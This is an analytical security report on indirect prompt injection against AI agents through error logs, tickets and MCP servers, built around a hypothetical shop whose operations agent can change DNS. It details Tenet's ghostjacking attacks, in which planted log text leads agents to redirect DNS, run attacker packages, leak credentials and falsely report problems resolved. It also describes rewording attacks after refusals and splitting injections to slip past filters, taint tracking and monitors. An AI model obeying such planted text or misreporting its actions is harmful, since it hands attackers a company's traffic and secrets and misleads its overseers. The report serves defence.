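It is also unclear whether these organisations had agreed to take part. Propelex, a secondary source, calls them consenting. The Hacker News and Hackread don't mention consent, and Tenet's label on its traffic would be most useful to a security team that did not expect it. If the organisations had not agreed, the tests were closer to a real attack, and the results are better evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. Running code on other people's machines without their consent would also raise an ethical question.

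### Ghostjacking through Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry

At the DEF CON security conference on August 9, 2026, Tenet presented attacks through three services under the name "ghostjacking". The Cloudflare attack is the closest to the shop's situation, because it ends with a change to DNS records. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies, and its firewall blocks requests that look dangerous. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives the fullest account of the attack:

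1. The attacker sends a request that the firewall will block. The planted text is in the User-Agent header, which normally identifies the visitor's browser.
2. The firewall blocks the request and logs the header.
3. Someone asks an agent to review the log and fix any problems.
4. The agent reads the planted text, which resembles the output of a security scanner and describes a problem with the company's DNS.
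5. The agent changes the DNS record for the company's domain, and adds another that makes one name an alias for a second.

The company's web and email traffic can then go to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent also reports the issue as resolved, so the analyst who asked for the review has little reason to check.

In the demonstration, a Cursor agent read the log through one Cloudflare MCP connection and changed the DNS records through another. It needed both connections to move the domain. An agent with only the first could have given the analyst a false report, which the analyst might have acted on. The shop's operations agent has the same combination of access.

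Tenet reported that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek gives a fuller trial count. If Tenet ran exactly ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 56% to nearly 100%. This shows that the attack is practical against this model, but the range is too wide to rank Claude Code against other agents or to show that ghostjacking works more often than agentjacking. Anthropic has since released newer models.

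The Datadog attack is more like the one in June. Datadog collects logs and other operational data, and companies put a Datadog client token in their web pages so that visitors' browsers can send reports to Datadog. An attacker can use the token to plant a false alert. An engineer then asks an agent to check for errors, and the agent runs the command the alert recommends. Tenet demonstrated this on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and obtained environment secrets and cloud credentials. The press accounts give no success rate.

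The August version of the Sentry attack adds a second agent, Seer, which Sentry uses to analyse errors. When Cursor calls Sentry's MCP server, Seer reads the planted report and presents the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor then runs the attacker's package. This resembles the cross-tool forwarding that Hao and Tan warned about, except that Seer also rewrites the text. A harness that recorded only the immediate author would attribute the fix to Seer, and a check that looked for the attacker's original wording might miss it.

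Tenet believes the same weakness exists wherever an agent reads outside data and can act on it, and gives Splunk connected to a build system as an example. That seems likely, but the reported demonstrations cover only the three services.

### How many organisations are exposed

Tenet searched the internet for organisations that might be open to these attacks. It found one of the things each attack needs, but the others are harder to see from outside.

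| What Tenet found | Number | What an attack would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a Sentry DSN that accepts outside reports | 2,388 | An agent that reads the reports and can run commands |
| Datadog client tokens in public pages and headers | Over 2,700 | An agent that reads the logs and can run commands |
| Organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare MCP set-up | At least 48, six of them in the Fortune 500 | An agent that reads blocked requests and can change settings |

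A public DSN is normal, so most companies in the first row are using Sentry as intended. HEAL Security reports that only 71 of the 2,388 (about 3%) were in the Tranco list of the top million sites. The Cloudflare row is the smallest but probably the most informative, because the organisations in it seem to have connected agents.

Some published estimates are far larger than the six Fortune 500 companies that Tenet confirmed. Forkast reports that more than 15,000 organisations are exposed through Cloudflare, including 27% of the Fortune 1000, which would be 270 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's report on ghostjacking describes half of Fortune 500 companies as vulnerable. That estimate seems to be based on how many companies use the products, because the same article reports that 42% of the Fortune 500 use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but a company can use Cloudflare without giving an agent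 access to its logs.

### Comparing the success rates

Tenet's rates are much higher than the 31.9% that Hao and Tan measured across all their attacks, even though Hao and Tan used older models. This doesn't show that newer models are easier to deceive, because the two groups used different attacks, tasks and permissions. An attack that asks a coding agent to run a package, for example, closely resembles the agent's routine work.

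Whether an agent carries out an attack also depends heavily on the wording. Tenet used one AI session to write an attack on another, with memory turned off so that neither knew about the other. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that each time the target refused, "its refusal revealed the wording it would accept", and that the target eventually carried out the attack. A test that tries each of a fixed set of texts once would have counted the early refusals as successful defences. An attacker with access to the same agent can keep trying in private and plant only the version that worked.

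This is a reason to take Tenet's high rates seriously, but not as averages. They estimate how often an agent acts on text prepared for that agent. A company worried about a targeted attack needs that estimate more than the average over many crude attempts.

Approval settings may matter as much as wording. Many coding agents can ask the user before they run a command, but the press accounts don't give the approval settings for the trials. Tenet Security states that agentjacking needs no user interaction beyond the developer's normal workflow, but for some developers that workflow includes approving commands. If a developer had to approve the package, the 85% would partly measure how often people accept what an agent proposes. Otherwise, it would measure only the model's behaviour and would apply more directly to the shop, where nobody approves the agent's changes.

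### Whether a trusted source makes agents more compliant

Tenet attributes the success of both attacks to agents treating what an MCP server returns as authoritative, and therefore following text they might have questioned elsewhere. The reported success rates cannot establish this, because the text arrived through a tool in every case. A researcher could test the explanation by giving an agent the same request, permissions and planted text, and changing only whether the text came from a web page or an internal server.

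There is some reason to expect a difference, because Anthropic's guidance allows more trust in established tools, as described above, and tool output often describes what an agent should do next. But the attacks had other advantages. The text looked like Sentry's own guidance, it proposed a fix when the developer had asked for one, and the fix used an ordinary programming command. An agent that searched the web for the error and found the same fix might well have run it too.

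In the attack through Seer, Cursor accepted a fix that Sentry's own agent had endorsed. Endorsement by a more trusted source may have made Cursor more likely to comply, but Cursor was also among the agents that had acted on Sentry reports without any endorsement in June. Tenet would need to compare the success rates of the two versions to find out whether Seer's involvement made a difference.

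## Why filtering outside content does not cover internal tool results

The shop's filter for web pages and incoming email would not stop attacks like Tenet's, because results from the error-log and ticket servers do not pass through it. It is a perimeter filter, which removes or blocks suspected instructions in content arriving from outside the organisation. Even if it recognised every attack in that content, an attacker could still reach the agent by filing a ticket.

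### What a perimeter filter reads and blocks

Google runs such a filter for Gemini, its AI assistant, in Gmail and Docs. When a user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, classifiers (here, models trained to recognise malicious instructions) check the messages first. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini leaves out any messages that contain malicious instructions and summarises the rest. If every message contains them, it gives no summary. Google's guide for administrators adds that the user sees a notice when the filter has blocked or excluded something.

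Microsoft sells a filter, Prompt Shields, that customers can add to their own models and agents. It checks what the user types for attacks and, separately, checks third-party documents, emails and web pages for hidden instructions. Customers choose whether it only flags suspicious text or also blocks it. An optional feature, spotlighting, re-encodes outside text so that the model treats it as less trustworthy than the user's request.

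These filters are worth having, but Google doesn't present its own as complete. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Google keeps a catalogue of newly discovered attacks, generates variants of them and retrains its classifiers on the results.

### How internal results avoid the filter

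Tool results often reach the model without passing through the filter. Microsoft's filters for chat models examine the latest user message by default. The program agentgateway, which passes requests between applications and models, can apply Amazon's filter to them, but it reads the content of tool calls only if the operator changes a setting. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that filters around the model don't reach the data an agent gets from tools and MCP servers, and shows customers how to check each result.

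Where a check on tool results exists, someone has to turn it on, and that person may see little reason to do so for internal tools. Microsoft's check is in preview, and Microsoft lists failure to configure it as one reason harmful content gets through. Under Microsoft's set-up guide, the check is enabled if the answer to "Does the agent call external tools?" is yes. The team that built the shop's agent, which calls only the company's own servers, might well answer no. AWS's sample code similarly applies strict content filtering to a web search tool. It applies only personal data detection to a tool that returns the company's customer records, although in many companies customers write part of those records.

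A filter may also cover only some of what an MCP server sends. When Google Cloud's Model Armor protects Google's own MCP servers, it scans tool calls, their results and the tools' error messages. It does not scan tool descriptions or "resources", which are documents or records that a server offers at their own addresses instead of through a tool. The filter would therefore scan a log returned by a search tool, but not the same log if an agent read it as a resource.

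An email filter may never check a customer's message, even one that starts as an email. Google's filter examines an email when a user asks Gemini to read it. If a customer writes to the shop's support address and the ticket server turns the message into a ticket, no AI system has read the email at that point, so a filter that works like Google's has not run. Customers who use the web form don't send an email at all, and the database may hold years of tickets from before the company bought any filter. Even tickets that passed a filter may contain attacks it didn't recognise, and they stay in the database after the vendor retrains its classifier to catch those attacks.

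Storage also removes the signs that text came from outside. An incoming email has a sender's address, which a filter can compare with the company's domain. But when the shop's application copies a visitor's browser header into an error record, the record lists the application as its source. In Tenet's Cloudflare attack, the firewall blocked the hostile request but copied its header word for word into a log that the agent would read.

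Hirschberg (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Tool Output Is Two Events (Your Screens Read One)*, observes that companies label web pages and email as untrusted but not their own ticket stores or customer databases. He argues that they apply the trust label to a whole system because that is what they reviewed and integrated, but an attacker needs only one field in it that accepts free text. Hirschberg is the chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells cloud security software. A ticket is already inside the company's systems when the agent requests it, but he overstates the point when he calls tool output the one injection channel that "never crosses your perimeter". A web search is also a tool, and even a ticket crossed the perimeter when the customer filed it.

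An attacker can also split the text across several records. One ticket might mention that the shop has a new standby machine at a certain address, and another might report that the checkout recovers when traffic goes to the standby. Neither looks like an attack, so a filter that checks each ticket on arrival would probably pass both. It can't detect a message that appears only when the agent's search returns the tickets together.

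Checks on incoming text do not stop an attacker who has compromised the server, because the attacker can write the hostile text when the agent calls the server, after every ticket, email and header has passed inspection. Only a check between the server and the model might catch it.

### The least trusted author

The shop's mistake was to label text by the connection it came through. Its filter treats a web page as risky and a ticket as safe, but the risk depends on who could have written the text. The correct rule is that a tool result is only as trusted as the least trusted party able to write any part of it. For a result r, this is

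T(r) = min T(w), taken over every part p of r and every w in W(p),

where W(p) is the set of people and programs able to write or alter part p, and T(w) is how far the company trusts w. The rule asks who is able to write the text because the company usually can't tell who did. It therefore gives the same answer before and after an attacker arrives.

Consider the record that the shop's checkout creates when a payment fails:

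| Part of the record | Who can write it if the server works correctly |
|---|---|
| Time of the failure | The error-log server |
| Name of the service | The shop's application |
| Error message | The application, which may quote part of the visitor's request |
| Address requested | Any visitor |
| Browser header | Any visitor |

Three of the five parts can contain a visitor's words, so the record as a whole deserves no more trust than an anonymous visitor, which is about as much as a web page, and the shop does filter web pages. If a misconfigured server lets strangers submit whole records, they can also write the service name and their own error message. If an attacker has compromised the server, W(p) includes the attacker for every part, even the time.

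Under this strict rule, if a search returns 200 records and one contains a visitor's header, the whole result gets the visitor's level of trust. Most useful internal servers would then return untrusted text, and one might object that a label applied to nearly everything gives the company very little information.

But some internal tool results deserve more trust than others. If the agent asks only how many errors each service produced in the last hour, the result consists of numbers and service names, all written by the company's own software. A visitor can raise a number by causing errors, but can't insert text into the result. As long as the server is sound, this result deserves more trust than the records it summarises.

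More seriously, the company must know who can write to each field (W(p)), and fields such as profile biographies are easy to overlook. When nobody knows who can write to a field, it is safest to assume that outsiders can.

### Coverage and accuracy

A filter's detection rate is a poor guide to a company's exposure unless the company also knows how much of the hostile text the filter examines. Let c be the share of all hostile text that passes through the filter, and d the share of that text which the filter catches. The share it misses is

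(1 − c) + c(1 − d) = 1 − cd.

The term 1 − c is the share of hostile text that never reaches the filter, and c(1 − d) is the share that the filter checks but does not detect. The values below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Coverage c | Detection rate d | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | 30.7% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 30.07% |
| 95% | 99% | 5.95% |

In the second row, the company uses a filter that makes a tenth as many errors as the one in the first row, but the total amount of missed text hardly changes because nearly all of it never reaches the filter. In the third row, the company applies the original filter to more channels and misses only about a fifth as much text as in the first row.

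The formula overstates the filter's protection because it treats c as fixed. An attacker who learns that tickets skip the filter will file a ticket. For that attacker, c is zero, and the filter catches nothing regardless of its detection rate.

The detection rate is also easy to get wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for prompt injection and found that 39 of its 43 planted texts never reached the agent, although the benchmark counted each as an attack. A defence could get credit for resisting attacks that never took place. The benchmark also overstated how often attacks succeeded, because it recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent used it for the user's own task. When Shaw applied this method to recorded runs, the success rate was 21.7%, compared with 1.2% when checking what the agent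 had done with the tool.

### Filtering every tool result

The shop could instead filter every tool result, including those from its own servers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a gate that intercepts each result before it enters the model's context and runs several detectors on it, from fixed text patterns to trained models. The gate then blocks the result, flags it, or quotes it in a form that marks it as data. This raises c and also covers text that a compromised server generates at the last moment. It would be a clear improvement for the shop over a list of exempt servers.

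An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's documentation lists eight kinds of tool that support its check on tool results, and MCP servers are not among them. The check has no effect on tools that aren't on the list, even when the customer has turned it on.

Where the check does work, it adds little delay. The filter takes an estimated 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it runs, according to the same documentation. If the shop's agent reads 60 results during an incident, that adds three to six seconds.

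Checks that use a full language model take more compute. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes one for long texts such as emails. The harness gives the result to a model and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If so, the harness either rejects the result or has the model remove the passage that prompted the call. This makes sense when a user only wants an email summarised, but it suits an operations agent badly, because a genuine record of a full disk should make the agent call a tool to inspect the disk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a model can't identify hostile text by checking whether the text affected its behaviour, because legitimate evidence affects its behaviour too.

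False alarms are probably the bigger problem. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 60 results is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. In Microsoft's system, a detection in a tool result stops the agent, so nearly half of the shop's night-time investigations would halt with the checkout still broken. The real false-alarm rate could well be higher for logs than for ordinary documents, since genuine error messages often recommend a command to run.

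A team in this position will be tempted to exempt the servers that cause the most alarms. Microsoft's advice on false positives in Prompt Shields suggests considering an exemption for "trusted input sources". It also suggests flagging suspicious text without blocking it, but Microsoft's overview of its filters indicates that this option is available for models and not for agents. A team whose ticket server causes many false alarms could therefore exempt it and end up with the shop's original configuration.

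Two tests give a little evidence of how much useful work such checks prevent. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared defences in a simulated environment. Combining spotlighting with a language-model detector reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 96%. Shaw tested a related defence, in which a second model reviews each call the agent proposes instead of each result it reads. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, as the agent, adding the reviewer raised the failure rate on harmless tasks to 11.5% and stopped no additional attacks, though only one of the 43 attacks had succeeded without any defence.

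Detectors can do well against attacks that don't adapt to them. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. Spotlighting and a detector together cut the rate at which the smaller model obeyed planted instructions from 67% to 12%, and the larger model's from 86% to zero. But the attacker used a fixed set of texts. The paper cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks against 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success against most of the 12 had been reported as close to zero.

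Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a persistent attacker, who beat every combination of prompts and detectors within 25 attempts. This is limited evidence because the simulation assumes that such defences weaken with repeated attempts, which the results from the larger real model contradicted. Nasr and colleagues' results are better evidence. Tenet's method of revising an attack after each refusal would also work against a detector if the attacker had a copy of the detector to practise on.

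Some attacks contain no instruction for a detector to find. *PIPES* (2026) describes *Attacks by Content*, a 2025 paper by Schlichtkrull, which showed that misleading documents can subvert research agents without embedded commands. Schlichtkrull's defence has the agent compare documents and judge which sources to trust, rather than search for commands. The false error explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted pose the same problem for operations agents. To reject a false report that one of the shop's machines has failed, a filter would need data on which machines are running. A compromised server can also omit records, and a filter will find nothing suspicious in an empty result.

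The shop should still filter its internal results, because the delay is small and many attacks are crude. But *Beyond Pattern Matching*, which proposes the gate, concedes that content-based detection can't replace limits on what the tools can do. The company has to plan for some hostile text getting through.

### What published work assumes about the server

Research on protecting agents covers servers that relay an outsider's text. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) lists support tickets and earlier tool output among the texts an attacker may control, and the attacker in *AgentSentry* (2026) may insert a database record or poison a stored note. But this research generally assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the tools themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* states that "The adversary controls content, not code", and *AgentSentry* trusts the "tool wrappers",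 the local code through which the agent uses its tools. *ROPE* (2026) states, "we assume that the agent and its tools function correctly". Aljumaily and colleagues include "tool implementations" in their trusted base and treat attacks that compromise them as out of scope. Shaw writes, "We assume tool implementations are correct".

Studies of servers exclude different attacks. Hou and colleagues assume "non-malicious parties" and a "non-compromised environment", and exclude attacks through compromised code, supply chains or deployment infrastructure. They count authentication faults only where these produce an unsafe flow of data. Padilla looks for servers that an attacker could take over, and calls a compromised or misconfigured server an "amplifier" of the attacker's influence over an agent. But the study excludes "client-side" indirect prompt injection because it "targets the AI client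 rather than the server".

| Condition of the server | The five papers on defending agents | The two studies of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Relaying | Within scope | Hou and colleagues trace outside text into results; neither study measures how agents respond |
| Misconfigured | Outside the stated assumptions if the fault is in the tool | Both look for faults, but neither follows a false result to an agent's action |
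| Compromised | Mostly excluded by assumption | Hou and colleagues exclude it; Padilla shows how it might happen and stops there |

None of the seven papers tests the case between the two groups, in which an attacker has altered an approved internal server that now sends false results to an agent. Hao and Tan connected a malicious server to agents, but they added it for the experiment rather than altering one that the agents' owners had approved and relied on for months.

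The exclusions are reasonable for individual papers, and a defence may work outside its stated scope. Shaw, for instance, treats everything a tool returns as untrusted, including output from tools the agent called for a legitimate purpose. A defence built that way would treat a false ticket from a compromised server the same as one filed by a customer. The assumption of correct tools matters more when the compromised server also carries out actions. If an attacker controlled the shop's DNS tool, the agent could request a harmless change, a check on its calls could approve it, and the tool could then make a different change and report success.

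## Defences on the agent's side that do not rely on the server

A company also needs defences that work after hostile text has passed its filters and reached the model. Several are designed on the assumption that the model may obey an attacker. They put ordinary program code between the model and its tools to allow or block each proposed call. The result may depend on where a value in the call came from, what the user asked for, what the agent's permissions allow, or whether a person has approved the call.

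### Taint tracking in CaMeL and FIDES

Taint tracking marks data from untrusted authors and carries the mark to everything derived from it. When the agent proposes a tool call, the harness checks the marks on the arguments and blocks the call if the policy for that tool forbids them.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines this with two separate models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the system and describes how it works. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text, for instance to pull an address out of an email. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result in a variable, with a record of its sources and who may read it. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the arguments and their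 records, then allows or denies the call.

The planning model never sees the tool results, so hostile text cannot add a step to the plan. The text can still change a value the plan uses, and the policies exist to catch this. It can also affect which branch of the program runs, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out, but only among branches the plan already contains.

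Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model plan one step at a time like an ordinary agent. Each piece of data has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. (It also has a confidentiality label, which limits where the data may go.) When the system combines data, the labels combine too:

T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U,  U ⊔ U = U.

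One untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted. A finer-grained version labels each piece of data with the set of people who could have written it, and combining two pieces takes the union of their sets. This is close to the rule that a tool result is only as trusted as its least trusted author.

If a tool returns an untrusted field while the model's context is still trusted, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but its whole context then becomes untrusted. For a call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, a typical policy on consequential actions requires

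ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T,

where ℓ(f) is the label of the context in which the model chose the tool.

### A DNS change under taint tracking

Suppose an attacker sends the shop a web request whose browser header claims that the main web machine has failed and that a standby is ready at a certain address. The request causes an error, and the shop's application copies the header into the error log. Later the on-call engineer asks the operations agent to repair the checkout. With FIDES and correct labels, the attack would go as follows:

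1. The harness labels the engineer's request T.
2. The agent searches the log. The harness labels the time and the service name T, and the error message, requested address and browser header U.
3. The harness puts the three untrusted fields into variables. The model sees when the checkout failed, and the names of the variables.
4. The model asks the separate model for the address of a working machine. The answer is the attacker's address, and the harness stores it in a new variable labelled U.
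5. The model proposes pointing the shop's domain at the address in that variable.
6. The policy for DNS changes requires T throughout. Since T ⊔ U = U, the harness blocks the call and tells the model that it broke a policy. The agent can continue the investigation or report what it found.

If the model had opened the header at step 4, the harness would have blocked every DNS change and deployment for the rest of the task, including correct ones.

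### What taint tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and plants hostile instructions in the data. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none did. (Both counts leave out cases that the researchers judged the benchmark to have scored wrongly.)

However, the researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do this because it doesn't know which attacks it will face. The result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are correct, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone would label the fields correctly.

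The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the loss in three of the four settings by keeping untrusted text out of the model's context. The exception is travel, where the policies allow many of the tools to act on untrusted data anyway. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, so a current model would probably lose less. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the loss from their own extension of CaMeL tends to shrink as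 models improve.

A better model won't remove all of the losses, though. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if the right tool calls depend on what the tools return. Only 5% of the workspace tasks are data dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. Repairing a fault is nearly always data dependent, since the engineer wants the agent to read the log and decide what to do, so the shop should expect losses more like those in banking.

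Aljumaily and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, against 84% with no defence. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67%, perhaps from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper. Tallam and Miller, who work at the security company SentinelAI, add that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. An operations agent can probably tolerate that delay. The policies may be a larger burden, because each tool needs one and a company with hundreds of tools may end up with inconsistent rules.

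### Who marks an internal server as trusted

People decide which labels to attach. In FIDES, developers write wrapper functions that label each tool result. In Costa and colleagues' example, results from a corporate database search are trusted, but results from a public web search are not. CaMeL also treats the output of some tools as trusted, and Nikolaou and colleagues put the rules for this in the policy configuration. Neither system can detect that customers write part of a database.

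At the shop, the team that exempted both servers from the filter would also choose the labels, and would quite likely mark the servers as trusted for the same reason. But FIDES allows a separate label for each field, so a team that knew that visitors write the browser header could label the header untrusted and still trust the service name.

Now suppose the team labels everything from the error-log server T. The DNS attack changes at step 2:

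1. The harness labels the engineer's request T, as before.
2. The agent searches the log, and the harness labels the whole record T, including the browser header.
3. The harness hides nothing, so the model reads the attacker's claim that the main machine has failed.
4. The model proposes pointing the shop's domain at the attacker's address.
5. The harness computes T ⊔ T = T and allows the change.

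The tracking worked, but every later step inherited the first label without testing it. If the shop investigated afterwards, it would find a trusted call with trusted arguments in the harness's records.

CaMeL would do somewhat better, because its planning model doesn't receive tool results, even trusted ones. The attacker couldn't add a DNS change to a plan that lacked one. But a plan for finding and repairing a fault may well include a branch that changes DNS, and the policy would then allow the attacker's address because its source counts as trusted.

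A correct mark can also be lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2, and planted an instruction in an SQL database. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first agent fetched the records and the second summarised them, and neither changed its plan. The second agent then put the summary in its request to the third, which sends messages. The third agent treated this request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

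Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the marks on the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap left by protecting each agent separately, but an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target it.

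Multi-CaMeL would not help if the shop's agent copied a customer's words into an incident report for another agent to read later, because an ordinary ticket server has nowhere to store a taint mark. The second agent's harness would have to mark the text as tainted again.

### Checking each call against the task

A harness can also check whether the call belongs to the task, regardless of where its values came from. Aljumaily and colleagues compared four such checks, which they call monitors. The simplest only lists the tools the agent may use. Two others also examine the arguments, one more thoroughly than the other. The strictest allows only what the user's task needs and limits where confidential data may go.

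The researchers first counted how many of 33 working attack variants each monitor would let through. Some variants, for example, added the attacker's address to a list of permitted recipients. They then ran their two Qwen2.5 models on 13 tasks, with 156 attack attempts for each model and defence.

| Monitor | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, smaller model | Attacks that succeeded, larger model |
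|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Thorough argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Limited to the task | 1 | 1% | 8% |

The strictest monitor did well even though the two models behind it were easily deceived into proposing the attacker's call, which they did in 64% and 84% of attempts. It did not measurably reduce the number of harmless tasks completed, and it helped the smaller model by blocking that model's own mistakes. The two kinds of argument check look equally good in the tests on real models because these models didn't disguise their arguments. An attacker who tries many disguises would do better against the weaker check.

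All the attacks that got past the strictest monitor came from one task, in which the user asked for a report on a pressure reading and the attacker made the agent write a false report. The agent had permission to write the report, and no check on the call could detect that it was false.

Aljumaily and colleagues add taint tracking as a second layer. Once a session has read untrusted content, it is marked as tainted, and a person must approve even minor changes. Their threat model counts every tool that reads data, including database queries, as a possible channel for attacks. They only simulated this layer and did not build labels for particular servers. In the simulation, the mark survives an attack with a fixed probability, normally 95%. Wrongly labelling a server as trusted would correspond to losing the mark. When the mark never survived, the average harm from a fully compromised model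 rose from 0.22 to 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 10, but severe actions stayed at zero because the monitor still blocked them. A wrong label in this design therefore removes the extra review, while in FIDES it can remove the only protection.

The monitor needs to know what the task is, and in a test with 13 prepared tasks that is easy. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, derive it from the user's request. A gateway, a program between the agent and the company's systems, reads the authenticated message and issues a short-lived certificate stating which kinds of action the request justifies and on which records. Text from attachments, tool results and the agent's memory cannot add to the certificate. The certificate can only narrow the agent's standing permissions:

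P(session) ⪯ P(static),

where ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks the arguments of each remaining call. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, for example, the gateway refuses a call that would enter 2,350.

This defence doesn't depend on any label for the log server. If the engineer asks only why the checkout is failing, the certificate covers only reading, and the gateway refuses a DNS change even if an attacker has compromised the server. But the engineer asked the agent to repair the fault. A certificate for that request must either include DNS changes, which leaves the attack possible, or exclude them, which leaves some faults unrepaired. Zhu and Wang propose splitting such requests. The first certificate would let the agent find the fault, and the gateway would issue a second only after the engineer had named the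 change. This is safer, but the agent can't finish the repair while the engineer is asleep.

In 306 trials with real models, the gateway let through no completed unsafe action. However, it accepted proposals that went beyond the request at a rate of 9% to 27%, depending on the model. All of these were drafts awaiting review, so the result relies on a reviewer rejecting them. A stricter procedure removed them but also blocked much legitimate work. Zhu and Wang exclude malicious server operators, as well as tools that depart from their declared behaviour.

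A simpler version uses a classifier to pick the tools that a request needs and hides the rest. When Shaw tested one, it stopped the single attack that had succeeded without a defence and had little effect on harmless tasks. One attack is too few to show that this works better than the alternatives.

### Narrow permissions

The company can also remove permissions that the agent rarely needs, regardless of the request. This doesn't require judging the text or the task, and the limit holds even if every server returns false data.

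Limiting where an agent may send data is a well-supported defence. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) planted instructions in the descriptions that web pages supply for link previews. Their agent, running on a small Qwen2.5 model, sent out secrets from its context in about 89% of 480 runs. Defences in the prompt gave limited protection, but a list of permitted domains and a check on redirects were considerably more effective. Splitting a secret across several requests cut the amount visible in any single request by 73%, so inspecting outgoing data is less reliable than restricting where it may go.

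A list of permitted domains would have stopped the package in Tenet's Sentry attack from sending secrets to an unlisted address. It would not stop the DNS attack on the shop, because the agent sends the DNS change to the company's own DNS service, which the list would permit. The permission on the DNS tool has to be narrower. The harness could let the agent point the shop's domain only at company machines on a list that the agent cannot edit. An attacker could still point the domain at the wrong machine on that list, but not at a machine outside it.

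Restricting a permission hinders the agent more if it needs that permission often. The shop rarely has to move to a new address, so the company would lose little by reserving that for an engineer. Deployments are harder to restrict because a legitimate repair often requires new code. The company could perhaps let the agent restore the previous version on its own and require approval for any other deployment.

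### Approval by someone other than the agent

When the agent needs a dangerous permission, the harness can make it propose the change for someone else to decide on. In Zhu and Wang's system, a risky call becomes a draft. The gateway works out what the change would affect and uses a hash to tie the approval to that exact change. If the agent alters the target afterwards, the approval no longer applies.

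The approver needs information that the attacker didn't supply. In Tenet's Cloudflare attack, the agent reported the problem as resolved, and it could also describe the attacker's DNS change as a routine switch to the standby. An engineer who sees only a request to switch the checkout to the standby has nothing to check. The request should show the old and new addresses and whether the new one is in the company's own list of machines.

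People may also approve such requests without reading them. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", and Tallam and Miller of users who approve warnings by reflex, but neither gives a rate. An overall approval rate would be hard to interpret, because most of what an agent proposes deserves approval. To judge the defence, a company would need to know how often its reviewers approve harmful proposals. It could test this by occasionally sending them fake ones that would do nothing if approved.

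Aljumaily and colleagues had to assume a rate for their simulation. Their reviewer catches a harmful call with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k,

where L is the average number of approval requests per harmless task and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests in the attack. With L = 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful calls at first, but only 36% after ten earlier attempts. With no monitor in front of the reviewer, a fully compromised model that kept asking always obtained a severe action in the end. Even a reviewer who never tired gave way in 93% of cases, because a 10% chance of error adds up over many requests.

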